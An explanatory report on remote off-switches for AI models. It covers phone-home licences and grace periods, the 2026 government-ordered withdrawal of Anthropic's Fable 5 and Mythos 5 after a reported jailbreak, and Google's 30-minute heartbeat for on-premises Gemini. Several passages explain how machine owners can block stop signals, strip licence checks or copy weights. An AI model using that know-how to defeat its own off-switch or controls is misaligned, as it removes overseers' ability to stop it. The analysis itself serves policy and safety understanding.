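# Can a cloud-dependent AI model be switched off remotely? Phone-home requirements as kill switches

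## What it takes to switch off an AI model remotely

A kill switch for an AI model is any means by which someone other than the user can stop the model from running or put it out of the user's reach. Whoever operates the servers behind an online model already has one. A model on someone else's machine is harder to stop, because its developer can do so remotely only while the model needs continuing permission to run and the machine's owner cannot remove that need. A phone-home requirement creates this need by making the software or hardware contact a remote party regularly to keep working.

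### Where a model runs

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the model, called inference, uses them to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, even if the developer objects or has gone out of business. So the first things to establish about any model are where the weights are stored and who controls that machine.

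The best-known models run on their developers' own servers. Users send and receive text over the internet and never hold the weights, so the developer can stop a model by refusing requests. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government order obliged it to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Cutting the power would be harder. An explainer on kill switches in The Indian Express (2026) points out that there is no single plug to pull, because AI systems run in many data centres around the world and backup systems protect their work during an outage. This matters less for a hosted model if the developer still controls the software that admits requests, because it can stop answering them while leaving every machine on.

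Some developers also sell their models through a cloud partner, such as Amazon's Bedrock service. AWS's *Data protection* page explains that Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, one per developer in each region, and that the developers have no access to those accounts. Amazon can therefore shut off the copy itself, while the developer has to go through Amazon to stop it and cannot see the logs of who is using it. The servers' location matters less than customers may hope. According to an article for businesses on the legal site Mondaq, hosting a model in the UK does not prevent a technology company from connecting to the data centre and shutting the service down.

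A bank or a ministry may instead run a model on an internet-connected machine in its own server room. According to the Mondaq article, a shutdown then requires some form of outside access and works only if the user does not jailbreak the device (modify it to escape its restrictions).

Other machines are air-gapped, with no link to the internet or other outside networks. Closed commercial models can also run on machines that are nearly this isolated. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory had moved to a classified network earlier that year. A developer has no ordinary way to send a message from its servers to such a machine.

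Finally, a model may run on anyone's computer. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), one benefit is that people can use a model where the internet is unreliable or where sensitive data must stay on the premises. The hardware can be modest. In November 2026, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) was running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with about 27 billion weights, on his laptop.

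### Stop commands and permissions that expire

The most obvious way for a developer to stop a model on a customer's own server is to send a stop command to software there, which then shuts the model down. This works well if the customer cooperates. An unwilling customer can block the command without touching the model, by unplugging the network cable or adding a firewall rule, and the model keeps running because the command never arrives.

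Alternatively, the developer can issue a licence that expires after a set time or amount of use, and the model runs only while the licence is valid. The developer can stop the model by not renewing the licence. If the customer unplugs the network cable, the model can't receive a new licence and stops when the current one expires. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the control that a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving.

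In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose AI chips that need a licence to run. They write in a footnote that refusing to renew an expiring licence is "the only reliable way" to build a remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device and could block any stop signal. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) considers the harder case of chips in unknown locations, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection, where no "off" signal can reliably reach them.

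The argument is partly about incentives. A stop command works only if the owner lets in an unwanted message, whereas the owner wants a new licence and will make sure it arrives. In Petrie's design, the request for a new licence probably passes through the chip's owner, and if the network fails, someone can carry the request and the reply on a storage device. An expiring licence can therefore stop even an air-gapped machine, which no stop command sent over the internet can reach. If a technician has to bring in a new licence every month, whoever issues the licences can stop the machine by not sending the technician.

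All of this assumes that the owner cannot forge a licence, reuse an old one or disable the part that checks it. The issuer prevents forgery by signing each licence with a secret key, and prevents reuse by making each licence valid only for one random number that the device has just generated. The check is the weak point. On an ordinary server it is code on a machine that the owner controls, and a skilled owner may find the instruction that tests for a licence and remove it. Petrie and colleagues want to put the check inside tamper-proof hardware for this reason. Their footnote should therefore be read as saying that an expiring permission is necessary for a remote off-switch in hostile hands, but not sufficient, since a determined owner could bypass many such permissions.

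The same reasoning applies to rules other than licences. Petrie and colleagues discuss chips that must confirm their location by exchanging signals with a trusted computer elsewhere, a rule meant to keep them out of countries where they aren't allowed. They also discuss chips that must install an update every three months or stop working, which is meant to keep their software current. Both rules also create an off-switch, because the trusted computer's operator can refuse to respond and the updates' developer can withhold them.

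### Fail closed, fail open and the grace period

A system fails closed if it stops when contact or permission is missing, and fails open if it keeps running. Spotify downloads are an everyday example of failing closed. According to Spotify's *Listen offline* help page, subscribers must go online at least once every 30 days or they may lose their downloaded tracks, even though the files are already on their phones. Spotify says the rule lets it collect the play data it needs to pay artists.

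The 30 days are a grace period, the time a system keeps running after its last successful contact. The length of this period determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. Suppose a licence lasts three days and the software renews it once a day. If the developer decides to refuse the next renewal, the model will stop two to three days later, depending on how recently the software last renewed. A blameless customer whose connection fails has the same two to three days to repair it. In general, if a licence lasts for a time T and the software renews it at intervals of h, the system stops between T − h and T after a refusal, and it will keep running through any outage shorter than T − h.

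The faster a model can be switched off, the less time its operators have to fix a lost connection, so the designer has to weigh the risk of a slow shutdown against that of a mistaken one. Petrie treats a broken connection as one of the dangers to guard against and recommends licences that last long enough, days for instance, for operators to restore contact by other channels. Someone mainly worried about a dangerous model in the wrong hands would want a much shorter period, and would have to accept that a network fault may stop customers who have done nothing wrong. This choice does not arise with a hosted model, because a user who loses the connection immediately loses access to the model.

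### Stopping a model, cutting off a user, deleting the weights

"Switching off" an AI model can mean several things. A developer who stops a model ends its use for everyone who depends on that copy or service. Cutting off a user leaves the model running for everyone else. Deleting the weights destroys that copy, and the model is lost if no other copy exists.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways to govern AI models while they are in use, divides the off-switch of a hosted platform into four measures. A provider can slow a customer's access, suspend a particular customer, retire one version of a model on a published timetable, or close the whole platform in a catastrophe. Ansari reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS and concluded that each company has built such a switch only in part. Anthropic's usage policy sets out an escalation from throttling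 to suspension to termination. OpenAI gives notice by email and on a web page before it retires a model, and Google and AWS follow their standard procedures for withdrawing a cloud service. These procedures cover individual customers and ageing versions, and Ansari cites none for an emergency halt of an entire platform.

Cutting off a single customer is the most ordinary of these powers, and providers reserve it in their terms. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page says that, after signs of a violation, Amazon may ask customers about their use of the service and may suspend their access to a particular model or to all of Bedrock. The Mondaq article quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a customer, without liability for the consequences, if the law prohibits the service or if providing it would become materially more expensive. A customer can therefore lose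 access to a model for reasons unrelated to safety or the customer's own conduct.

None of these measures alters or deletes the weights. Anthropic could restore access to the two models withdrawn in June 2026 only because it still had their weights. In a post on 30 June, which Willison reproduced, Anthropic announced that the US Department of Commerce had lifted its controls on the models and said it would begin restoring access the next day.

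The owner of a machine can block a remote order to delete a model's weights, just as they can block a stop command. A wrongful deletion is also harder to undo than a wrongful shutdown, because the model has to be delivered again rather than just relicensed. Petrie and colleagues propose chips that wipe any secret information if somebody tampers with the enclosure, but they keep this mechanism separate from the rest of the device so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

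### Four questions

Many products contact their makers regularly, but most of this traffic doesn't let anyone switch the product off. Four questions help identify the traffic that does.

1. Does the system stop when it loses contact? If it only reports usage or looks for updates, and carries on when it gets no reply, then it phones home without being subject to a kill switch. If it does stop, the grace period shows how long the remote party would have to wait.

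2. Can the remote party refuse one chosen user? A rule that applies to everyone alike gives its author less power over any particular customer than a licence that the author can grant or withhold case by case. Small details of design can settle this. In the location check that Petrie and colleagues describe, the trusted computer can shut down one particular chip if the chip's signals identify it. Anonymous signals would take most of that power away, although the operator could respond by ignoring every chip that does not identify itself.

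3. Can the user get round the check? The answer depends on the user as well as the check. Ansari judges that the off-switches of hosted platforms are ready for use against ordinary users and against companies that cooperate. Against a state that runs the servers itself he rates them inadequate, and in fact none of his twenty mechanisms earns a rating of "adequate" against that opponent. These are one researcher's ratings, with a second rater checking a sample of seven mechanisms, but the pattern is what one would expect, because nearly all of the mechanisms need the cooperation of whoever operates the machine.

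4. Do other copies exist? A perfect switch on one copy does nothing to the next. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that even if a developer shared weights with only a small group, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is less pessimistic about open-weight models, on the ground that running them at scale still takes specialised computers in large clusters, which most people cannot afford and which authorities can find. Both can be right. A shortage of large clusters limits how many people a stray copy can serve, and does little to stop a small group from running a dangerous model for itself. *The Closing Window* thinks it very likely that such a model would fit on a cluster that nobody monitors.

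## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: hosted models withdrawn by government order

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter, and by the end of the evening no customer anywhere could use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two newest models. Both were hosted models, so Anthropic could withdraw them simply by no longer answering requests. The government had no technical means of shutting them off itself, so it made Anthropic do it, relying on a reading of export law that lawyers quickly disputed.

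### Release, withdrawal and return

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards, the mechanisms that keep a model from helping with dangerous requests. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

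In a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, without an export licence (a government permit). He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

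Anthropic announced the same evening that it was removing both models for all users. IsDown, a site that collects outage notices, lists the company's notice at 12:50 am on 13 June (*We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026). That time is probably UTC, which would put the notice at 8:50 pm in Washington, about three and a half hours after the letter.

Mythos 5 came back first, but only for some organisations. Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted his terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, including major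 companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained under the 12 June restrictions, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about eighteen days. Anthropic was not immediately free to supply Mythos 5 as it liked, even though the legal controls had ended. In its post of 30 June, the company wrote that it was still coordinating with the government over access for its other partners in the United States and abroad.

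### What Anthropic and its cloud partners switched off

Programs send requests for a hosted model to an endpoint, a web address where the provider's servers accept them. In AWS's sample code for Fable 5, a request contains the endpoint's address, a key that identifies the customer's account, the name of the model and the user's question. A provider can use any of the first three to refuse service. Closing the endpoint cuts off every model served there, and cancelling a key cuts off one customer. Refusing requests that name a particular model withdraws that model from everyone and leaves the rest of the service running.

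In June, requests that named Fable 5 or Mythos 5 returned an error. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which now handles requests that Fable 5's safeguards block. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 by changing the model name in their code, with the same endpoint and key, though the answers might be worse.

Anthropic could withdraw the models by itself only on its own platform. Amazon controls Bedrock, so Anthropic had to ask Amazon to withdraw them there. In a notice preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Amazon told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions. Amazon complied, and if it had refused, it would have faced the Commerce Department itself because it is an American company.

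Access to the models returned through the same two routes. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services and promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". It was back on Amazon Bedrock in less than a day. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports a successful test on 1 July.

### Why an order about nationality stopped everyone

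Lutnick's order applied only to use of the models by foreign nationals (people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents), both inside and outside the United States. To obey it and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality. The order took effect immediately, and the company wrote that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

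The information a provider ordinarily has about a user does not reliably establish citizenship. A billing address or the origin of an internet connection shows roughly where a customer is, so a provider could mistake a Canadian engineer working in Boston for an American, or an American on holiday in Toronto for a Canadian. Business accounts are harder still, because a whole workforce may share one key. Legion, a litigation-technology company that used Fable 5, employed developers who worked from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Even a provider that knew everything about Legion would not have known which employee was making a request.

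The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect "a global kill switch". The scope of such a switch depends on how precisely the provider can target it before the deadline. On 12 June, Anthropic could target specific models but could not separate users by nationality. The letter of 26 June was easier to apply selectively because Lutnick listed organisations and exempted their foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to match accounts to the list.

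Providers may learn to distinguish between users by nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have spared American users the June shutdown. They would also make it politically easier for a future government to issue a similar order, since American customers would keep their access and have no shutdown to protest.

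### The dispute over the jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Both sides agree that this report led to the order, but they disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar" and now co-chair of the President's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that officials had warned Anthropic of the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The government then imposed the control "reluctantly", he said, and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. He also wrote, in a passage Rozenshtein quotes, that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An unnamed senior White House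 official told Politico, according to IAPP, that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate.

On 12 June Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It had seen a demonstration of the jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it wrote that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that the finding was too narrow to justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. It said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

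Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and another developer's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the reported technique. The classifier stops the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

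More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, Freifeld reported for Reuters. A person close to Anthropic also told her that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is less sympathetic to Anthropic. It points out that the company had advertised the dangers of this class of model at length, and then argued that a jailbreak of such a model gave attackers nothing new.

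The firm is right that this is awkward, but the two positions can be reconciled if the jailbreak opened only a small part of what the model could do, as Anthropic maintains. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the best evidence for this. It had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The government's case rests on officials' descriptions. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Some observers suspected a political motive because Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, but the technical dispute doesn't show whether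 they were right.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

Lutnick acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what may leave the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. The bureau can write a new rule, which usually requires public notice and comment, or send a company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and requires that company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Rozenshtein, the bureau had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

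*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two grounds Lutnick gave for his order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order, however, covered foreigners of every nationality, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

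A harder question is whether anything was exported. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, so is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, such as an overseas engineer who reads restricted designs in a California office. Users of Fable 5 only exchange text with it, and the weights and code stay on the server. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model. It cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

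The bureau's earlier advice also supports the critics. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that industry has widely relied on these opinions and that they are still on the bureau's website.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The bill would seem unnecessary if the bureau already had this authority, so its passage is good evidence that the House thought the bureau lacked it. That evidence is not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

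One argument on the government's side concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. If enough access lets someone reproduce much of a model, access may be a kind of release. Anthropic itself has complained of foreign laboratories distilling its models. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. People can reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

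Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helped somebody build a tool for cyberattacks might itself be controlled, because the regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. He thinks weights are the clearest fit for export law. But either theory supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. A control on dangerous answers would not affect most uses of Fable 5, unless the government could show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate those answers from harmless ones. A control on weights would affect only people who handle them, mainly Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might need to repair the flaw.

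Legion sued the government on 23 June to have the order set aside (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later without conceding that he had lacked the power to impose them. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Doubts about the order's legality did not slow the shutdown. Anthropic disagreed with the order but faced penalties for disobeying it, so it complied the same evening and argued afterwards.

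### GPT-5.6: a request rather than an order

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) likened this to the restrictions on Anthropic. However, OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans and was starting with a limited preview "at their request", and its account does not describe a directive. Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices made the request and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer.

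No customer lost a model, because GPT-5.6 had not been on sale. The government delayed its launch only briefly, and Automated Home dates the general release to 9 July. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI describes its participation as voluntary. But the government had just shut down a competitor's models with a single letter, and any company in OpenAI's position would find such a request hard to refuse.

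### Customers outside the United States

Choosing European servers did not protect European customers from the withdrawal, because Anthropic and Amazon must obey the US government wherever their machines are. When Fable 5 went on sale, Amazon offered it from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm, according to the company's news blog (Yun, 2026). A Swedish firm could therefore use the model without sending requests to a server in America, but Amazon revoked access in Stockholm along with everywhere else.

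Contracts offered little protection either. Anthropic's right to suspend its customers is typical of the industry, according to *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) by the law firm Bristows, which cites a Queen Mary University of London study of AI vendors' terms. Bristows adds that vendors often treat a government order as force majeure, an event beyond their control that excuses them from providing the service, while the customer usually still has to pay. Large customers may be able to negotiate proper notice, a lower fee if they must use a weaker model, or the right to leave without penalty. Such clauses determine who bears the financial losses from a shutdown but can't prevent it.

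The June shutdown probably did limited harm, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Opus 4.8 still worked, so few businesses are likely to have depended on it. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported a complaint by the British MP Al Carns that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. Losing a model they had used for a year would have hurt them far more. The shutdown alarmed foreign governments because it showed that Washington could withdraw a model and would do so even to allies.

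Britain asked for an exemption but was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when members of the House of Lords pressed a minister on 16 June, she cited £1.6 billion of investment in British AI companies and hardware and declined to comment on American export decisions. She also confirmed that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before release, so even close cooperation with the developer had not secured continued access.

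The European Union's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Nolan reports that the EU relies on outside countries for more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing. Nine days before the shutdown, the European Commission had proposed laws to reduce this dependence, including a plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Stockholm example suggests that Americans could still switch off models in new European data centres if American companies ran the centres, or if the best models in them were American. France's Mistral, the EU's strongest developer, still lags behind its American rivals. Under the proposal, only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong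 standard of European control.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. Companies may move more slowly than governments. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall (2026) in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* that almost nobody had taken the risk of an American cut-off seriously before that weekend, and that there was no ready alternative. Birchall also cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 46 per cent of British organisations said political instability was pushing them to keep their AI work in their home market, though some 43 per cent still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty.

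The practical advice for such firms is mostly to have a fallback. Mondaq's article recommends arranging a second AI provider or a manual workaround, and using older models where they are good enough, because governments are more likely to order the newest ones switched off. In June, an older Claude model or a second American provider would have kept a business running. Neither would help much if an order covered several companies and all their models. To protect against that, a firm would need a model it could download and run itself, and Bristows observes that such models usually take some months to match the leading closed ones.

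## Gemini on customers' own servers: shutdown after 30 minutes without contact

A firm that fears a shutdown like the one in June might try to run the model on its own premises. Google sells Gemini, its family of frontier models, for use on a server that the customer buys and houses. In one version, the server must stay in constant contact with Google. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the model shuts down if contact fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, and stays down until contact returns. This is the clearest phone-home requirement on any frontier developer's model.

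The product is part of Google Distributed Cloud, a form of Google's cloud software that runs outside Google's own data centres. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. The air-gapped version is fully disconnected and runs on machines that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware, and Google manages the software over the internet. Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The connected version entered public preview, a trial stage before general sale, on 3 September 2025 (Google Cloud, *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes*, 2025).

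Customers of the connected version do not get the newest models. The documentation that contains the 30-minute rule lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. In April 2026 Sambi announced a preview of the latest Flash models for connected customers with newer Nvidia chips, but did not mention a heartbeat or a time limit for those machines. By October, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) listed Gemini 4 on the company's hosted service.

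### From a certified server to a stopped model

Google documents most of the steps between a lost connection and a stopped model. It says less about how it protects the stored weights and what a restart involves, so the description of those steps below is based on how confidential computing usually works.

The customer must buy one particular Dell server, the only hardware Google's software runs on. It has two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, the chips that do most of the model's calculations. Under Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*, the customer must run a checking program on the server and send Google the results, along with the server's service tags and the identification numbers of its disk drives. A Google technician then visits to install the software. Google therefore knows which machine the model is on, and which customer owns it, before the model first runs.

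Next, the server needs the model's weights. The installation requirements include a connection for downloading models from Google, and the server has six large drives that hold data for the model's protected environment. Google presumably encrypts the weights before sending them and releases the key only to a machine that has passed its checks. This is an inference, but without a safeguard like this, a customer could remove a drive and copy the weights, and the later steps would protect very little.

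Encrypting the model in storage doesn't protect it while it runs, because it must then be in readable form. Google therefore uses confidential computing, hosting the model in a confidential virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine is a simulated computer inside a real one, and whoever administers the real one can read everything in its memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that only the processor holds, so even an administrator sees only scrambled data. SiliconANGLE reports that Google's platform supports this protection on GPUs, which also need the weights, as well as on ordinary processors.

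Google then uses remote attestation to verify that the protected environment is running the right software. In Intel's system, the processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key tied to that chip. Intel's certificates show that the key belongs to a genuine Intel processor. Google can compare the fingerprint with that of the software it installed. If the customer has altered the software, for instance by removing the instruction that shuts the model down, the fingerprints no longer match. Attestation therefore detects the kind of tampering that is the main weakness of a licence check on an ordinary server.

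Google documents its use of Intel's attestation service, but not the exact comparison it makes. The customer has to subscribe to Intel's certification service and give Google the access keys. The customer's firewall must also let the server reach Google's attestation service and Intel's, which has a separate address.

According to the documentation, the attestation service also sets up the heartbeat between the server and Google. Google does not give the interval between heartbeats, which must be well under 30 minutes for the limit to make sense. Google also does not say where the timer runs, but it must run on the server, because Google can't send a shutdown order once the connection is lost. The timer would have to be inside the protected environment, since a customer who could reach it could keep resetting it. Google's replies must also be hard to forge, or a customer could set up an imitation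 of Google's server on the local network.

After 30 minutes without contact, the virtual machines shut down. The unencrypted copy of the weights should then be gone from memory, leaving at most an encrypted copy on the drives. When contact returns, the software presumably restarts, passes attestation again, gets the key and loads the weights. Google tells customers to contact their representative to resolve attestation problems, so some failures also need a person to fix them.

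How long a restart takes depends mainly on where the weights are stored. Reading them from local drives would take minutes, but downloading them again could take much longer. The server's eight GPUs have 141 gigabytes of memory each, or about 1,130 gigabytes in all. A model that filled that memory would take about two and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, the minimum connection speed Google requires. Gemini 2.5 Flash may be far smaller, and the large local drives suggest that Google doesn't rely on a fresh download every time.

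### Thirty minutes or seven days

A refusal by Google and a cut internet cable look the same from the server's side. If the grace period is T, either one stops the model after about T. An outage of length L, where L is longer than T, keeps the model down for L − T plus restart time.

Suppose the customer's connection fails for two hours. If the model shuts down after 30 minutes without contact, it is then unavailable for at least 90 minutes, even though the server still has power and employees can still reach it over the local network. If the limit is seven days, nobody notices any change. However, a customer whom Google wanted to cut off would then keep the model for a week instead of 30 minutes.

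| Event | T = 30 minutes | T = 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20-minute outage | Model keeps running | Model keeps running |
| Two-hour outage | Down for about 90 minutes, plus restart | Model keeps running |
| Ten-day outage | Down for all but the first 30 minutes | Down for about three days, plus restart |
| Google refuses contact | Stops after about 30 minutes | Stops after about seven days |

According to Google Cloud's *Survivability mode*, a customer's ordinary programs on Google Distributed Cloud, the same platform that runs Gemini, keep running for up to seven days after the connection to Google fails. Google helps to restore service during that week but doesn't guarantee support afterwards. The platform can therefore run without contact for much longer than half an hour, so the short limit on Gemini is a choice. The limits probably differ because ordinary programs belong to the customer,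 and Google loses no secret if someone tampers with them.

The 30 minutes must be consecutive, which helps customers with poor connections. A line that failed for 20 minutes in every hour might never stop the model, because the count restarts whenever the heartbeat returns. Google also recommends two network connections per server. Both go to the customer's own switch, so they protect against a bad cable or a failed port but not against an outage at the internet provider. Customers need a line from a second provider for that.

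A second line wouldn't help if the fault were at Google's end. If the attestation service were down for more than half an hour, every connected Gemini server would presumably stop at about the same time. A longer grace period would give Google more time to fix the problem. A short grace period also makes sabotage easier, because anyone who can block a customer's connection for half an hour can stop the model without touching the server.

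The effect of a shutdown depends on what the customer uses Gemini for. Sambi's post quotes Junhee Lee, the chief executive of Samsung SDS, as saying that running Gemini locally lets the company analyse data from its factories for maintenance and quality control. A factory that did this on the connected version would lose the analysis half an hour into an internet failure, even if all its machines were still working. If it used Gemini only to summarise reports, staff could wait for the connection to return.

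### Can Google refuse one customer deliberately?

Google presents confidential computing as a way to keep secrets. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says it protects "model weights and prompt data in use". The customer's questions stay private, and according to NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, the model's owner can also guard against unauthorised access or tampering.

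The heartbeat fits this purpose. A thief or dishonest employee who disconnected the server to work on it undisturbed would have half an hour before the readable weights disappeared from memory, compared with a week under the rule for ordinary programs. This may explain why the limit is so short. A check meant only to make sure that customers pay, like the one in Microsoft's AI containers, is less urgent.

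The documentation describes a lost heartbeat as a fault to repair and never mentions using it to discipline customers. But the mechanism works the same way regardless of why Google stops responding. Google identifies each server by its service tags, drives, Intel keys and the customer's cloud account, so it should be able to stop responding to one server while still responding to the others. It could also respond but reject the server's attestation. Either way, the customer would lose the model without Google sending a stop command.

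Google also has other means of shutting the model down. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google manages the software on the server, while the customer looks after the hardware. The management traffic shares network addresses and a port with the attestation traffic, so a simple firewall rule that blocked Google's commands would also block the heartbeat. Preview customers who want to disable a cloud project on their server have to ask their Google representative, which suggests that Google's staff can do it themselves.

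Expiring access keys give Google a slower form of control. Programs need these keys to send questions to the model, and administrators create them with Google Cloud's tools, as Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints* explains. One kind of key expires after 14 days and another after at most 366. If Google closed a customer's account but left the heartbeat running, the customer would probably be unable to replace its keys and would lose access to the model as they expired.

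The contract lets Google use these powers for several reasons. Under Google Cloud's April 2026 terms of service, it may suspend a customer who pays late, or one who breaks its acceptable use rules and doesn't correct the violation within 24 hours of a request. It may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes that the law requires it, if it suspects that an outsider has gained access, or if the customer has broken certain restrictions, including one on violating export controls. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, reports that the terms Google revised in September 2026 also permit immediate suspension in some cases.

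Customers of a preview product have even less protection, because the terms that Google Cloud (2025) published in December 2025 let it change, suspend or discontinue the product at any time without notice. With a few exceptions, the terms also limit Google's liability to at most $25,000, far less than such a server costs. Google promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a product on general sale, though this promise doesn't restrict changes that the law requires.

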